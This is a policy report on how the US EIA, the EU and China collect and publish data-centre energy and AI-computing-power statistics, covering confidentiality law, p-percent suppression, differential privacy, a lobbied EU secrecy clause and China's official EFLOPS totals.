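EIA intends to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. When an agency promises confidentiality under this law and collects data for statistical purposes only, its staff may not use the data for anything else, and they may not release it in a form that identifies a respondent unless the respondent agrees. An employee who knowingly releases identifiable data without that agreement commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

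The law also bars any administrative, regulatory or law enforcement use of the answers that affects a particular respondent. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security could not get a company's form from EIA to check whether the company had told the truth in an export application. The 1974 act alone would not provide this protection, because it requires EIA to give company data to other federal agencies that request it for official use. Companies therefore have reason to care which law the final form cites, whether or not they must answer.

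Outside researchers can see individual answers under strict conditions. They apply through a common federal portal and must show that they cannot answer their question with public data. According to EIA's request for comments, those who will work at its Washington headquarters must then take training in the law, sign a non-disclosure agreement and affirm that they are US citizens, and their employers must also sign an agreement. EIA expects about 20 people a year to go through this process.

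Everyone else gets only statistics. Aggregating the data is not enough to satisfy CIPSEA, although people often describe the law as allowing publication "only in aggregate". It treats information as identifiable if a reader could work out whose it is "by either direct or indirect means". A state total fails this test if a company can work out a competitor's figure by subtraction. EIA therefore has to check every total before publishing it, which is a routine task in official statistics.

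### Laws and bills that would disclose more

A new federal law will give EIA a second source of figures on data centres. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on 3 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). Most of the law concerns permits and the cost of power lines. But Edwards cites a fact sheet from one of its sponsors, according to which utilities will have to report their electricity sales to data centres separately. 商傳媒 adds that they will use Form 861, which EIA already collects from them every year.

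EIA publishes most of Form 861 utility by utility. If it treats the new entries the same way, the entry for a rural cooperative with only one data centre customer will in effect disclose how much electricity that site buys, whatever EIA has promised the site's owner on Form EIA-872. Subtracting the national total on Form 861 from the one on Form EIA-872 would also show roughly how much power the industry generates on site, because utilities report only what they sell, while the pilots asked data centres about power they generate themselves as well.

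Grid operators are also building records. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported in July that PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states including Virginia, wanted a register of large users whose power it could cut during shortages. Federal regulators have since approved a plan requiring utilities to enter users of 50 MW or more in such a register, according to 商傳媒. A grid operator needs to know which site to disconnect, so a statistical promise like EIA's would defeat the register's purpose.

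Several bills in Congress would make far more information public. Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced the Data Center Oversight Act at the end of October 2026. It would require EIA to collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centres, including who owns them and how much energy and water they use. Owners would also have to disclose non-disclosure agreements with public officials. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a company could pay up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. Vindman argues that Virginians should know who is building near them and whether the cost will reach their electricity bills. A foreign analyst could add up the same site data to estimate a national total.

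A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán would require reports only from facilities that house AI systems and have a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. Operators would report their environmental impacts each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The reports would go online, except for confidential commercial information. If they include electricity use, the bill would give a better measure of large-scale AI than EIA's survey, because it would exclude ordinary data centres. Its value would also depend on how readily the EPA accepted claims that a site's power use is a commercial secret. The penalties are lighter than Vindman's. The EPA would first seek corrective action and could impose a fine, of unspecified size, once a report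 was six months late.

| Measure | Who reports | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data centres of 1 MW or more, to EIA | Statistics that identify no respondent |
| BAAJA (law) | Utilities, to EIA | Depends on how EIA treats the new entries on Form 861 |
| Data Center Oversight Act (bill) | Data centre operators, to EIA | Ownership, energy and water use |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act (bill) | AI facilities above 50 MW, to the EPA | Each report, less confidential commercial information |

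Another bill in the U.S. Congress, by Senator Dick Durbin, would have operators report to their states, and Representative Hillary Scholten's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026) would give the survey to the Commerce Department. Representative Chip Roy's proposal (U.S. Congress, 2026) would have the Energy Department report to Congress every year on energy and water, with water figures for each covered site. The House science committee voted 34 to 1 for a more modest bill that would standardise how the government studies data centres' energy and water use (Davidson, 2026, *House committee advances data center study bill*).

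Any of these bills that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control the House, which improves the chances of a mandatory bill there. Until one passes, EIA must find a way to keep its promise of confidentiality in an industry with a few very large firms.

### How a state total can expose its largest firm

Suppose four firms run data centres in a state, using 600, 300, 20 and 10 MW, and EIA publishes the state's total of 930 MW without naming any of them.

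The second-largest firm uses 300 MW. It can subtract this from the total of 930 MW to find that the other three firms use 630 MW combined. As an estimate of the largest firm's use, which is 600 MW, this is only 5 per cent too high. If the second-largest firm also knows that the two small firms together use between 20 and 40 MW, it can work out that the largest firm uses between 590 and 610 MW.

Other readers learn less. The 20 MW firm can subtract only its own 20 MW, which leaves 910 MW, and a member of the public has nothing to subtract. Neither can tell from the total whether the largest firm uses 600 MW or 900 MW. The largest firm can estimate the second-largest firm's use at 330 MW, which is 10 per cent too high. The worst case is therefore the second-largest firm estimating the largest firm's use, and statisticians design their test around it.

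The test is called the p-percent rule. The office adds up the use of every firm except the two largest and compares the result with a chosen percentage, p, of the largest firm's use:

*total − largest − second largest ≥ p% of largest*

The office can publish the total only if this condition holds. Otherwise, the total reveals too much about the largest firm. The left side equals the error in the second firm's estimate of the largest firm's use, because the second firm can subtract its own use from the total but not the small firms' use. In the example, the left side is 930 − 600 − 300 = 30 MW. With p at 10, the right side is 60 MW, so the total fails. The small firms would need to use twice as much power for it to pass.

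A lower p makes the test easier to pass. At 5 per cent, the requirement would be 30 MW and the same total would narrowly pass. Offices usually keep p secret because a reader who knows it can infer something from a withheld total. In this state, a reader who knew that p was 10 would learn from a blank entry that the small firms together use less than a tenth of what the largest firm uses.

### Why a second figure must go too

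When a total fails the test, the office withholds it. EIA prints a W in place of the number. Statisticians call each table entry a cell and call this step primary suppression. It is rarely enough by itself, because tables usually include totals, and readers can often work out a withheld number by subtracting the published entries from the total.

The state, labelled A here, might share a region with three others. Each of those has many firms of similar size and easily passes the test.

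| State | True use (MW) | Only A withheld | A and D withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 930 | W | W |
| B | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| C | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| D | 320 | 320 | W |
| Region | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

If the office withholds only A, anyone can subtract 700, 450 and 320 from 2,400 to recover the 930. The second firm can then subtract its own 300 as before, so withholding A protects nothing. The office must therefore withhold another state too, which is called secondary or complementary suppression. If it also withholds D, readers can work out only that A and D together use 1,250 MW. The second firm's estimate of the largest firm's use is then much looser, with the same lower limit as before and an upper limit of 950 MW.

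The second withheld cell has to be large enough to prevent a close estimate of the first. Suppose D used only 5 MW. The reader would know that A and D together used 935 MW, and the second firm could put its rival at no more than 635 MW, less than 6 per cent above the true figure. To meet the 10 per cent standard, the firm's upper estimate has to reach 660 MW, so D must use at least 30 MW. Statistical offices generally look for the set of extra cells that gives enough protection while losing the least information. Readers in D lose their state's figure to protect the firms in A, even though D's own firms didn't need protection.

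More cells have to be withheld when the table has columns as well as rows. If EIA also split each state's use between companies that run their own data centres and those that rent out space in them, then for each withheld cell it would have to withhold another in the same row and another in the same column. Those cells need the same protection, so EIA would usually have to withhold at least four, at the corners of a rectangle. With dozens of states and several columns, it would need software to choose which cells to withhold so that none could be worked out by any series of subtractions.

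That software can account only for the figures it is given. If one utility sells 600 MW to the largest firm in A, another sells 300 MW to the second, and EIA publishes data centre sales by utility on Form 861, the Ws no longer protect either firm. The same happens if Congress passes a bill like Vindman's and both firms' energy use appears online. EIA will have to plan the two forms together, and it cannot control what companies, utilities or grid operators publish themselves.

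### Differential privacy in a concentrated industry

Differential privacy, the formal method of adding noise, avoids these puzzles because its guarantee holds up whatever else a reader knows. The guarantee compares two imaginary cases, one with a particular firm's report in the data and one without it. For any set of possible published results *S*:

*Pr(result in S, with the firm) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in S, without the firm)*

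and the same must hold with the two cases exchanged. The office chooses ε (epsilon). When ε is 1, no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other, so a reader who sees the result can't be at all sure what the firm reported, or even whether it reported.

The office commonly keeps this promise for a sum by drawing the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the error equals the largest change any one firm could make to the sum, divided by ε. This works very well for a count of people, because one person changes the count by only one. The Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the 2020 census.

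One data centre company can change a state's total by hundreds of megawatts, and the noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest company that could exist. The office can't use the true maximum of 600 MW, because the amount of noise would reveal the number it was supposed to protect. It has to choose a ceiling, say 1,000 MW, without looking at the data. With ε at 1, the average error is 1,000 MW on a true total of 930 MW, and the published figure would be negative about one time in five.

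In a state where 930 firms use 1 MW each and none can use more, the total is the same, but the average error is 1 MW, which no user of the statistics would notice. The method fails in the first state because two firms use nearly all the electricity there.

The office could weaken the privacy guarantee by raising ε to 10. The average error would fall to 100 MW, about 11 per cent of the total, which would make the figure usable for some purposes. But a given result could then be 22,000 times as likely with the firm in the data as without it, which is a very weak guarantee. The second firm could subtract its own 300 MW from the published total and estimate its rival's load at about 630 MW, give or take 100.

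The office could instead count no firm for more than 100 MW. The noise at an ε of 1 would then average 100 MW. But the four firms would count as 100, 100, 20 and 10 MW, and the total of 230 MW would leave out three quarters of the electricity the office set out to measure.

The noise could also be set to protect individual sites instead of whole companies. This would require less noise, because no single site is as large as the biggest company. But each site's figure would carry only enough noise to hide that site, so a company with thirty sites would have much weaker protection for its overall size, which is often what competitors want to know.

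### The national total under the same rules

The p-percent rule is easy to satisfy for a national total. Suppose American data centres use 30,000 MW, of which the largest company uses 6,000 MW, the second largest 5,000 MW and the rest 19,000 MW. With p set at 10 per cent, the rule requires the rest to use only 600 MW, which is 10 per cent of the largest company's use. EIA can therefore publish the national figure to the nearest megawatt and still keep its promise to every respondent, even though the two largest companies use more than a third of the electricity.

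Suppression also lets an office keep the regional and national figures in the table. The office withholds state D along with state A for this reason, and would not need to withhold D if it dropped those figures. Of the methods here, only differential privacy could make the national figure inexact. If EIA set a ceiling of 8,000 MW for any one company and an ε of 1, the average error would be more than a quarter of the total. An agency whose job is to produce national statistics is unlikely to accept that when it can withhold a few states and publish the exact national figure. Cryptographic methods could let it compute the sum without seeing the individual forms, but it would still publish the sum.

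In a smaller country the p-percent rule might hide the national total, but only as a side effect. If the four firms in state A were a whole nation's industry, its statistics office would withhold the 930 MW total to protect the largest firm. If a fifth firm then opened a 50 MW data centre, the small firms would use 80 MW, more than the 60 MW the rule requires, and the office would publish a national total of 980 MW. The largest firm's use would be harder to estimate, but the national total would be no less useful to a rival state.

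Nobody in the American process is responsible for considering whether the total itself is sensitive. Congress wrote CIPSEA to protect respondents, and OMB's approval of a questionnaire depends mainly on whether the answers are worth the paperwork. By law, as EIA notes in its press releases, no other officer or employee of the government has to approve its data, analysis or forecasts. The Defense Department could object to a national figure for AI servers but could not veto it. To block the figure, it would have to persuade EIA to leave the question off the form, or Congress to change the law. The European Union also chose to publish national summaries from its data centre database.

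A foreign government will therefore be able to read the American total every year for free, but only after a delay. The 2027 survey would collect figures for 2026, and EIA will need time to check them, so the first total may not appear until data centres that were under construction in the survey year are already running. The annual cycle partly makes up for the delay, since EIA's older energy consumption surveys came out only once every several years.

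## The EU data centre database and its confidentiality clause

The European Union committed to publishing national totals more than two years before EIA proposed its survey. Since 2024, operators of all but small data centres have had to report once a year to a database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission publishes totals for each member state and keeps the figures for individual sites secret.

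### What operators must report

Article 12 of the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which was revised in September 2023, requires governments to make operators publish information about their data centres, and governments must write this requirement into national law. It covers every data centre with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment, and the information includes floor area, power, data traffic, and energy and water use. The article also requires the Commission to set up a European database that the public can read "on an aggregated level".

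The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) summarises the directive's two exemptions. Operators need not publish information protected by the law on trade secrets and confidentiality, and the duty to publish doesn't apply to data centres that provide services exclusively for defence and civil protection.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The Commission writes delegated regulations under a power granted by an earlier law, and they apply directly in every member state. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024 and must now report the previous calendar year's data by 15 May each year. They report through a national scheme if their government has one and otherwise directly to the Commission. The 500 kW threshold is half of EIA's and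 corresponds to about 340 H100s. Germany's own law sets a lower threshold of 300 kW.

Each report gives the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date, but not its tenants. Colocation data centres, where the operator rents out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers, made up 54 per cent of the sites in the first round. If an AI company puts 5,000 H100s in a rented hall, the database records the site's owner and operator but not the AI company. The EU therefore could not convert its count by location into a count by who owns the servers.

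### The indicators that bear on computing power

Operators report 24 indicators for each site, and most concern energy, water and heat. The most useful one for estimating compute is installed IT power, which is the sum of the rated power of all servers, storage and network equipment. An operator who can't work this out may instead report the load the building was designed to support. A half-empty building can then count as full, and the national total mixes the two measures.

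Another indicator, server capacity, may largely miss AI chips. Operators add up their servers' scores on SERT, a standard test of server performance. SERT was designed for general-purpose servers, and the regulation lets operators look up scores by the part number of the central processor, so a server could get much the same score with eight H100s in it as without them. Operators also need only include servers installed since the regulation took effect in 2024, and colocation operators were allowed to give partial figures for the first two rounds if they could not get the data from their tenants.

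| Reported for each site | Use for estimating compute | Published for each member state |
|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power | Maximum size of the AI fleet, if the figure is right | Total |
| Energy use of the whole site | How heavily the equipment runs, once cooling is taken off | Total |
| Energy use of the IT equipment | The same, more directly | Only through average PUE |
| Server capacity (SERT score) | Ordinary servers, not AI chips | No |
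| Storage and data traffic | Very little | No |
| Water use | Very little | Total |
| Name, owner, operator and location | Where to look for chips | No |

No indicator asks about AI chips, so a foreign analyst still has to guess what share of the power runs AI.

### Who can see the figures

The European Commission can see every report, and each government can see the reports from its own territory. The consultants who assessed the first round for the Commission signed a confidentiality declaration and received anonymised data on selected indicators, which did not include server capacity. Everyone else can see only the totals and averages that the Commission publishes on an online dashboard.

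Under the regulation, the Commission must publish the number of reporting sites in each member state, their distribution across five size categories, and their total IT power, energy use and water use. It must also publish average efficiency ratios, such as power usage effectiveness (PUE). It may break these averages down by size or type of data centre only where a category contains at least three sites.

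This is a weaker safeguard than the p-percent rule, because it counts sites regardless of their size or owner. Three data centres belonging to one company would pass. It also applies only to the averages. In the first round, a single site reported from each of Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta, so a national total for any of these countries would be that site's figures. Two sites reported from Luxembourg, one of 1 to 2 MW and the other above 10 MW. If different companies run them, each could subtract its own figures from the national total to get the other's exactly. The regulation requires the Commission to publish these totals and to keep each site's data confidential, but has no rule for cases where it can't do both.

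The regulation has no provision for a government to withhold its national total on security grounds. The closest is the directive's exemption for defence sites, which keeps them out of the count. The exemption is narrow, since a commercial data centre with a defence ministry among its customers still has to report. If every other site reported, a foreign analyst could roughly estimate the size of the exempt sites by subtracting the database's energy total from a national estimate of data centre electricity use. At present, too many ordinary sites are missing from the database for this to work.

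### How every site's data became confidential

The European Commission circulated a draft of the regulation, *first phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme*, in December 2023. Article 5 of the draft already limited public access to totals and averages, while giving the Commission access to all the data and each government access to its own country's. But it did not make the individual reports confidential. A journalist or local resident could have asked the Commission for one site's figures under the EU's ordinary rules on access to documents, and officials would have had to consider the request.

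Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identically worded paragraphs for the draft regulation, according to Schmidt and Joyner's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (2026) for the journalism group Investigate Europe. The final regulation, which the Commission adopted on 14 March 2024, includes the text almost word for word. The paragraph requires the Commission and governments to keep confidential "all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres". It also classifies the data in advance as commercially sensitive under two laws, one that people use to request documents from EU institutions and one that they use to request environmental information from governments.

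Schmidt and Joyner drew on research by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and AlgorithmWatch. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares the lobbyists' text with the Commission's and finds that a recital, an introductory paragraph explaining a law's purpose, was also copied. It also quotes DigitalEurope, which wanted the change because the Commission might have to release the data after "access requests from competitors and NGOs". Microsoft gave a similar warning about NGOs and wanted the restriction to cover national authorities too.

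The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official who asked not to be named added that the Commission had received many comments on the subject and had adopted a text reflecting them, "as per usual practice". The first claim is only partly right. The December draft never offered the public a list of sites with their energy use, but the new paragraph removed the chance to ask for one site's figures and have the request judged on its merits. In early 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to stress that they were obliged to keep data on individual sites confidential.

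The regulation's stated reason for the secrecy is to protect the "commercial interests of operators and owners". A competitor that knew a site's power, load and efficiency could estimate its costs and spare capacity. The companies also had reason to fear the NGOs, since local opposition can delay a new data centre. Neither reason applies to the national total, and the industry's amendment did not affect the publication of totals.

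### The argument under the Aarhus Convention

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the paragraph may break EU transparency rules and the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. The EU and all its member states are parties to the convention. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the blanket clause a clear violation. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades.

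Their argument allows for some figures to stay confidential. The convention lets an authority refuse a request for information on grounds of commercial confidentiality, but the authority has to interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest in disclosure. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argues that officials must therefore decide case by case what deserves protection. The regulation instead makes all 24 indicators confidential in advance at every site, including figures that no competitor could use. The convention also generally bars authorities from withholding information on emissions on commercial grounds.

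A second argument is that the regulation conflicts with the directive it is based on. A delegated regulation may fill in a directive's details but may not contradict it. AlgorithmWatch points out that the directive makes publication the rule and trade secrets the exception, while the regulation treats everything about an individual site as secret. The Commission could answer that its paragraph covers only the copies held by officials, and that operators must still publish their own figures under national law. In practice, how much they publish depends on whether each government enforces that duty and how freely operators can call their figures trade secrets. AlgorithmWatch says that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have lobbied in Germany to have site data classed as business secrets, citing the EU regulation as a reason.

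The scholars have the better case on energy and water, which are plainly environmental matters. Their case is weaker for the figures closest to compute, such as server capacity, which measures how much work the machines can do and is only indirectly linked to the environment. If a court struck down the blanket clause, the Commission might have to release a site's electricity use but could still have good grounds to withhold its server capacity. For an AI site, electricity use would reveal more than server capacity.

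Sources close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner another reason for the secrecy. They said officials worried that operators would stop reporting, despite the legal duty, if each site's figures became public. The worry is plausible, since the Uptime Institute, a data centre research and certification firm, reports in *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) that confidentiality concerns compromised the second round of reporting in 2025. But the clause was already in force by then, so it evidently didn't reassure everyone. A government that fears non-compliance can also enforce the law instead of offering secrecy.

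On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, asking her to "delete Microsoft's amendment". According to Joyner and Schmidt's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026), the MEPs cited the ten scholars and argued that the email to national authorities did not balance business confidentiality against the public interest, as required. They also found it worrying that the EU was withholding the data while planning to triple its data centre capacity. The MEPs wrote about the environmental effects of particular sites and did not ask for more information on national computing power.

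### How complete the totals are

About 770 data centres reported in the first round, which Schmidt and Joyner put at 36 per cent of those eligible. The Commission's 2025 assessment gives 35 per cent, based on an estimated 2,199 data centres in the EU, and The Journal's *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, the Irish version of the investigation, gives 38 per cent. The Commission considers only 80 per cent of the reported data accurate and reliable.

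All three percentages are less reliable than they look. Only 608 of the 770 sites reported more than 500 kW. Most of the others were smaller, and some did not report their power at all. The estimate of 2,199 comes largely from a voluntary online directory and includes sites of unknown size. Nobody knows how many data centres are above the threshold, so the true compliance rate cannot be calculated.

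The gaps vary widely between countries. The assessment counts 335 reporting sites in Germany, 73 per cent of the estimated number, and 133 in France, or 50 per cent. In Sweden only seven of about 103 reported. Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia provided no usable data. Estonia sent ranges instead of exact numbers for three sites, and the consultants could not add these up. The assessment attributes the gaps to late national systems, technical problems with bulk uploads and landlords who could not get data from their tenants. These explanations suggest that much of the missing data has little to do with secrecy.

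Ireland matters more than its size suggests, because American technology companies have built many data centres there. Only 18 Irish sites reported, out of 123 according to the assessment's estimate or 89 according to The Journal's 2024 count. By April 2026 the Commission had published no Irish total for 2023 or 2024, and Ireland had not yet written the directive into national law. The missing totals conceal less than they might, because Ireland's statistics office publishes how much electricity the country's data centres use. In 2023 they used more than all its urban homes.

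### What the totals show

The reporting sites used an average of 19.8 GWh each in 2023, or about 15 TWh in total if that average holds for all 770. The European Commission (2025) estimated that all EU data centres used 70 TWh in 2024. About a third of the sites therefore account for little more than a fifth of the electricity. If both estimates are right, the sites that did not report use nearly twice as much each as those that did, so the database would be missing many of the largest. The comparison is rough, partly because the 70 TWh may include server rooms too small to report. The Commission's estimates are also inconsistent, since its 2023 draft put consumption in 2018 at 76.8 TWh, more than the later figure for 2024, although the industry grew in between.

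A more basic problem is that the average figure for installed power is implausibly high. The assessment gives 17,075 kW per site, but the average site's computing equipment used only enough energy for a steady draw of about 1,760 kW, which would mean it ran at about a tenth of its rated power. Multiplying the average by 770 sites gives 13 GW, more than the industry's own estimate of 10.5 GW for all of Europe in 2023, reported in Enlit World's *Europe’s data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. The median of 1,287 kW is much more believable.

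A few bad entries could produce this result. If an operator enters a 2 MW site's power in watts in a field meant for kilowatts, the database will show a 2 GW site. The assessment cites outliers or mistaken units as suspected causes of some of its odd averages. Unless the Commission corrects such entries before adding them up, a single mistake can add more capacity to the total than an entire member state actually has.

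Germany's data is more usable. Its 335 reporting sites averaged 2,931 kW each, or about 980 MW in total. At Epoch AI's wattage per chip, that would power about 680,000 H100s if all their servers did AI work, which is far from true. A foreign analyst would learn that the reporting sites hold no more than that, but would learn nothing about the German sites that did not report. Satellite images and company announcements of large AI sites would be more informative.

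Comparing one year with the next is risky too. If the share of sites reporting rose from 36 to 50 per cent, the total would grow by nearly 40 per cent even if no one installed a server. An analyst would need to follow the same sites from year to year to separate this effect from real growth, and only the Commission and the governments can do that. The energy efficiency figures are less sensitive to missing sites because they are ratios, and a missing site is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. Together, the reporting sites used about 1.28 times as much energy as their computing equipment did, and renewable sources covered 87 per cent of their consumption, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

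More openness would help outsiders find errors. According to the Uptime Institute, the Netherlands has published its data more transparently than any other member state, and this exposed persistent data quality problems. When a government publishes only a total, the public can't tell whether one absurd entry is distorting it.

### Labels for individual sites

The European Commission now plans to make one kind of information about individual sites public. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), published on 21 September 2026, would give each data centre above 500 kW a sustainability label, much like the energy labels on refrigerators. According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the scheme covers energy and water use, the reuse of waste heat, clean electricity generated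 on site, and the ability to cut consumption when the grid is under strain. The first labels are due in 2027, and a review of the scheme is due by the end of 2028.

The labels would reveal little about compute. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), bases the energy class on PUE, with an A for 1.15 or below, a B for up to 1.25 and a C for up to 1.35. PUE is a ratio that measures how efficiently a site uses power regardless of how much it uses, so a 600 kW server hall and a 100 MW AI campus could both get an A. The labels could still help an analyst by confirming which buildings are data centres above the threshold.

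The March draft largely kept the 2024 confidentiality clause, according to AlgorithmWatch, and in May the Commission still signalled that it would do this. Most of what operators report about their sites would therefore stay secret even after the labels appear.

After the Commission approved the scheme in September, either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, had two months to object. That period ended around 21 November, but either institution can normally extend it by another two months. It is unclear whether either objected or asked for more time. A delegated regulation does not need a vote from either institution, so if neither objected, the scheme would become law once the EU published it in its Official Journal.

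Parliament can reject a delegated regulation but can't amend it, which helps to explain why the 35 MEPs wrote before the text was final. Rejecting it would require a majority of all MEPs, about ten times as many as signed the letter, and would leave the confidentiality clause in place because it is already in force under the 2024 regulation. The MEPs may have a better opportunity in 2027. According to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the Commission plans to propose a law on minimum performance standards in the second quarter of that year, which Parliament will be able to amend.

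## China's official totals of AI computing power

China's government publishes a separate total for AI computing, which it calls "intelligent computing power", whereas the EU's national totals combine AI with all other computing. Officials announce a new total every few months, and the industry ministry put it at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026. The United States has no equivalent figure because private companies own most of its data centres and measure them in different ways, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, reprinted from the South China Morning Post.

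### Definitions and figures

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) sets the targets for computing power and issues most of the totals. The National Data Administration, a newer agency in charge of data policy, also publishes figures. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued jointly with five other agencies, defines computing power as the ability of data centre servers to process data and output results. The total combines general-purpose computing, intelligent computing and supercomputing. Intelligent computing power comes from servers with accelerator chips, such as Nvidia's.

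China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gives the ministry's figure for the end of 2024, and People’s Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) gives its figure for March 2025. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) report the totals that vice-ministers announced for June 2025 and March 2026, respectively. The ministry gave the June 2026 total at a press conference on 20 July, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026).

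| Date | Intelligent computing power (EFLOPS) | Issuing body | Number format given |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 90 | MIIT | None |
| March 2025 | 748 | MIIT | None |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 16-bit |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT and National Data Administration | 16-bit |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 16-bit |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 16-bit |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | None |
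| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | MIIT | None |

MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communication industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS, up from 1,590. Reaching it in five years requires growth of about 44 per cent a year. The official total grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 9,800 EFLOPS around the end of 2027. The ministry either expects growth to slow sharply or has chosen a target it is confident of meeting.

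### How officials gather the figures

The older totals relied heavily on estimates. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), from a think tank under the ministry, explains how its researchers calculated AI computing power:

*sum over the last six years of (AI servers shipped that year × average computing power of an AI server that year)*

The shipment figures came from two market research firms, IDC and Gartner, so server owners did not have to report anything. The formula counts every server for six years and then drops it, whether or not anyone still uses it.

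For 2021, CAICT put China's computing power of all kinds at 202 EFLOPS when counting devices and 140 EFLOPS when counting data centres and intelligent computing centres. The ministry seems to have continued the narrower count of centres. Data Center Dynamics (2023) reported ministry totals of 180 EFLOPS for 2022 and 197 EFLOPS for 2023, both below the 2021 device count. It also reported that the ministry did not disclose its metric or method.

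Since then, the government has been connecting data centres to monitoring platforms. The 2023 plan called for better data collection through a "China computing power platform". That platform had reached ten provinces by September 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *China's smart computing power reached 788 billion billion times per second* (2025). The National Data Administration's annual report describes a separate trial platform. According to CCPIT's summary of that report, *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), this platform monitors 1,129 facilities but can schedule work on only 110,000 PFLOPS, about 7 per cent of the national total at the end of 2025.

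By the end of March 2026, a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, or about 72 per cent of the national total, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Dispatching means sending a customer's job to a data centre with spare capacity. Officials must have counted the remaining half a million or so PFLOPS some other way, perhaps from provincial reports, company reports or estimates.

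The platform's share of the national total may have fallen since. 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* (2026), a web post about a National Data Administration announcement, puts 1.45 million PFLOPS on the platform in July, or 59 per cent of the total. If that is right, the national total grew by 570,000 PFLOPS in four months, while the platform added only 80,000.

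Part of the reason may be that the government's plan for linking computing centres, *算力互联互通行动计划*, covers "public" computing power. It aims to connect the public capacity of leading companies by 2026 and most of the country's by 2028. "Public" presumably means capacity that others can hire. If so, a company that trains its own models on its own chips could stay off the platform, and officials would need another source to count those chips.

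Provinces and cities also publish totals. Jiangsu had 284 data centres in operation at the end of 2025, with 65.51 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), a report on how AI computing centres are used, gives figures from other local bodies, including 33 EFLOPS for Beijing, 100 for Shanghai and 62 for Shenzhen. Shenzhen's figure includes centres still under construction, so an analyst can't just add up the local totals. Local officials also have a reason to report high figures, because a national index ranks the provinces and Jiangsu's government advertises its second place.

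China is more open than the EU about some individual sites. For example, CAICT's 2025 report lists 6.93 EFLOPS for China Mobile's cluster in Harbin and 400 PFLOPS for a computing centre in Wuhan. Many of the centres it gives figures for belong to state-owned companies or local governments. The report gives no total for Alibaba, whose cloud business is one of the country's largest.

### The ninefold jump in early 2025

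The official figure rose from 90 EFLOPS in December 2024 to 748 EFLOPS in March 2025, and by June it was nearly nine times its December level. China can't have installed that much hardware in three months. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported that the number of standard server racks in use was only 18.5 per cent higher than in 2024.

Gu (2025) reported that IDC and the server maker Inspur had put China's intelligent computing power at 725.3 EFLOPS in 2024. The ministry's March figure is consistent with growth from that estimate, so the ministry may have switched to a similar measure. IDC (2025) predicted an increase of 43 per cent to 1,037.3 EFLOPS in 2025, far short of a ninefold rise.

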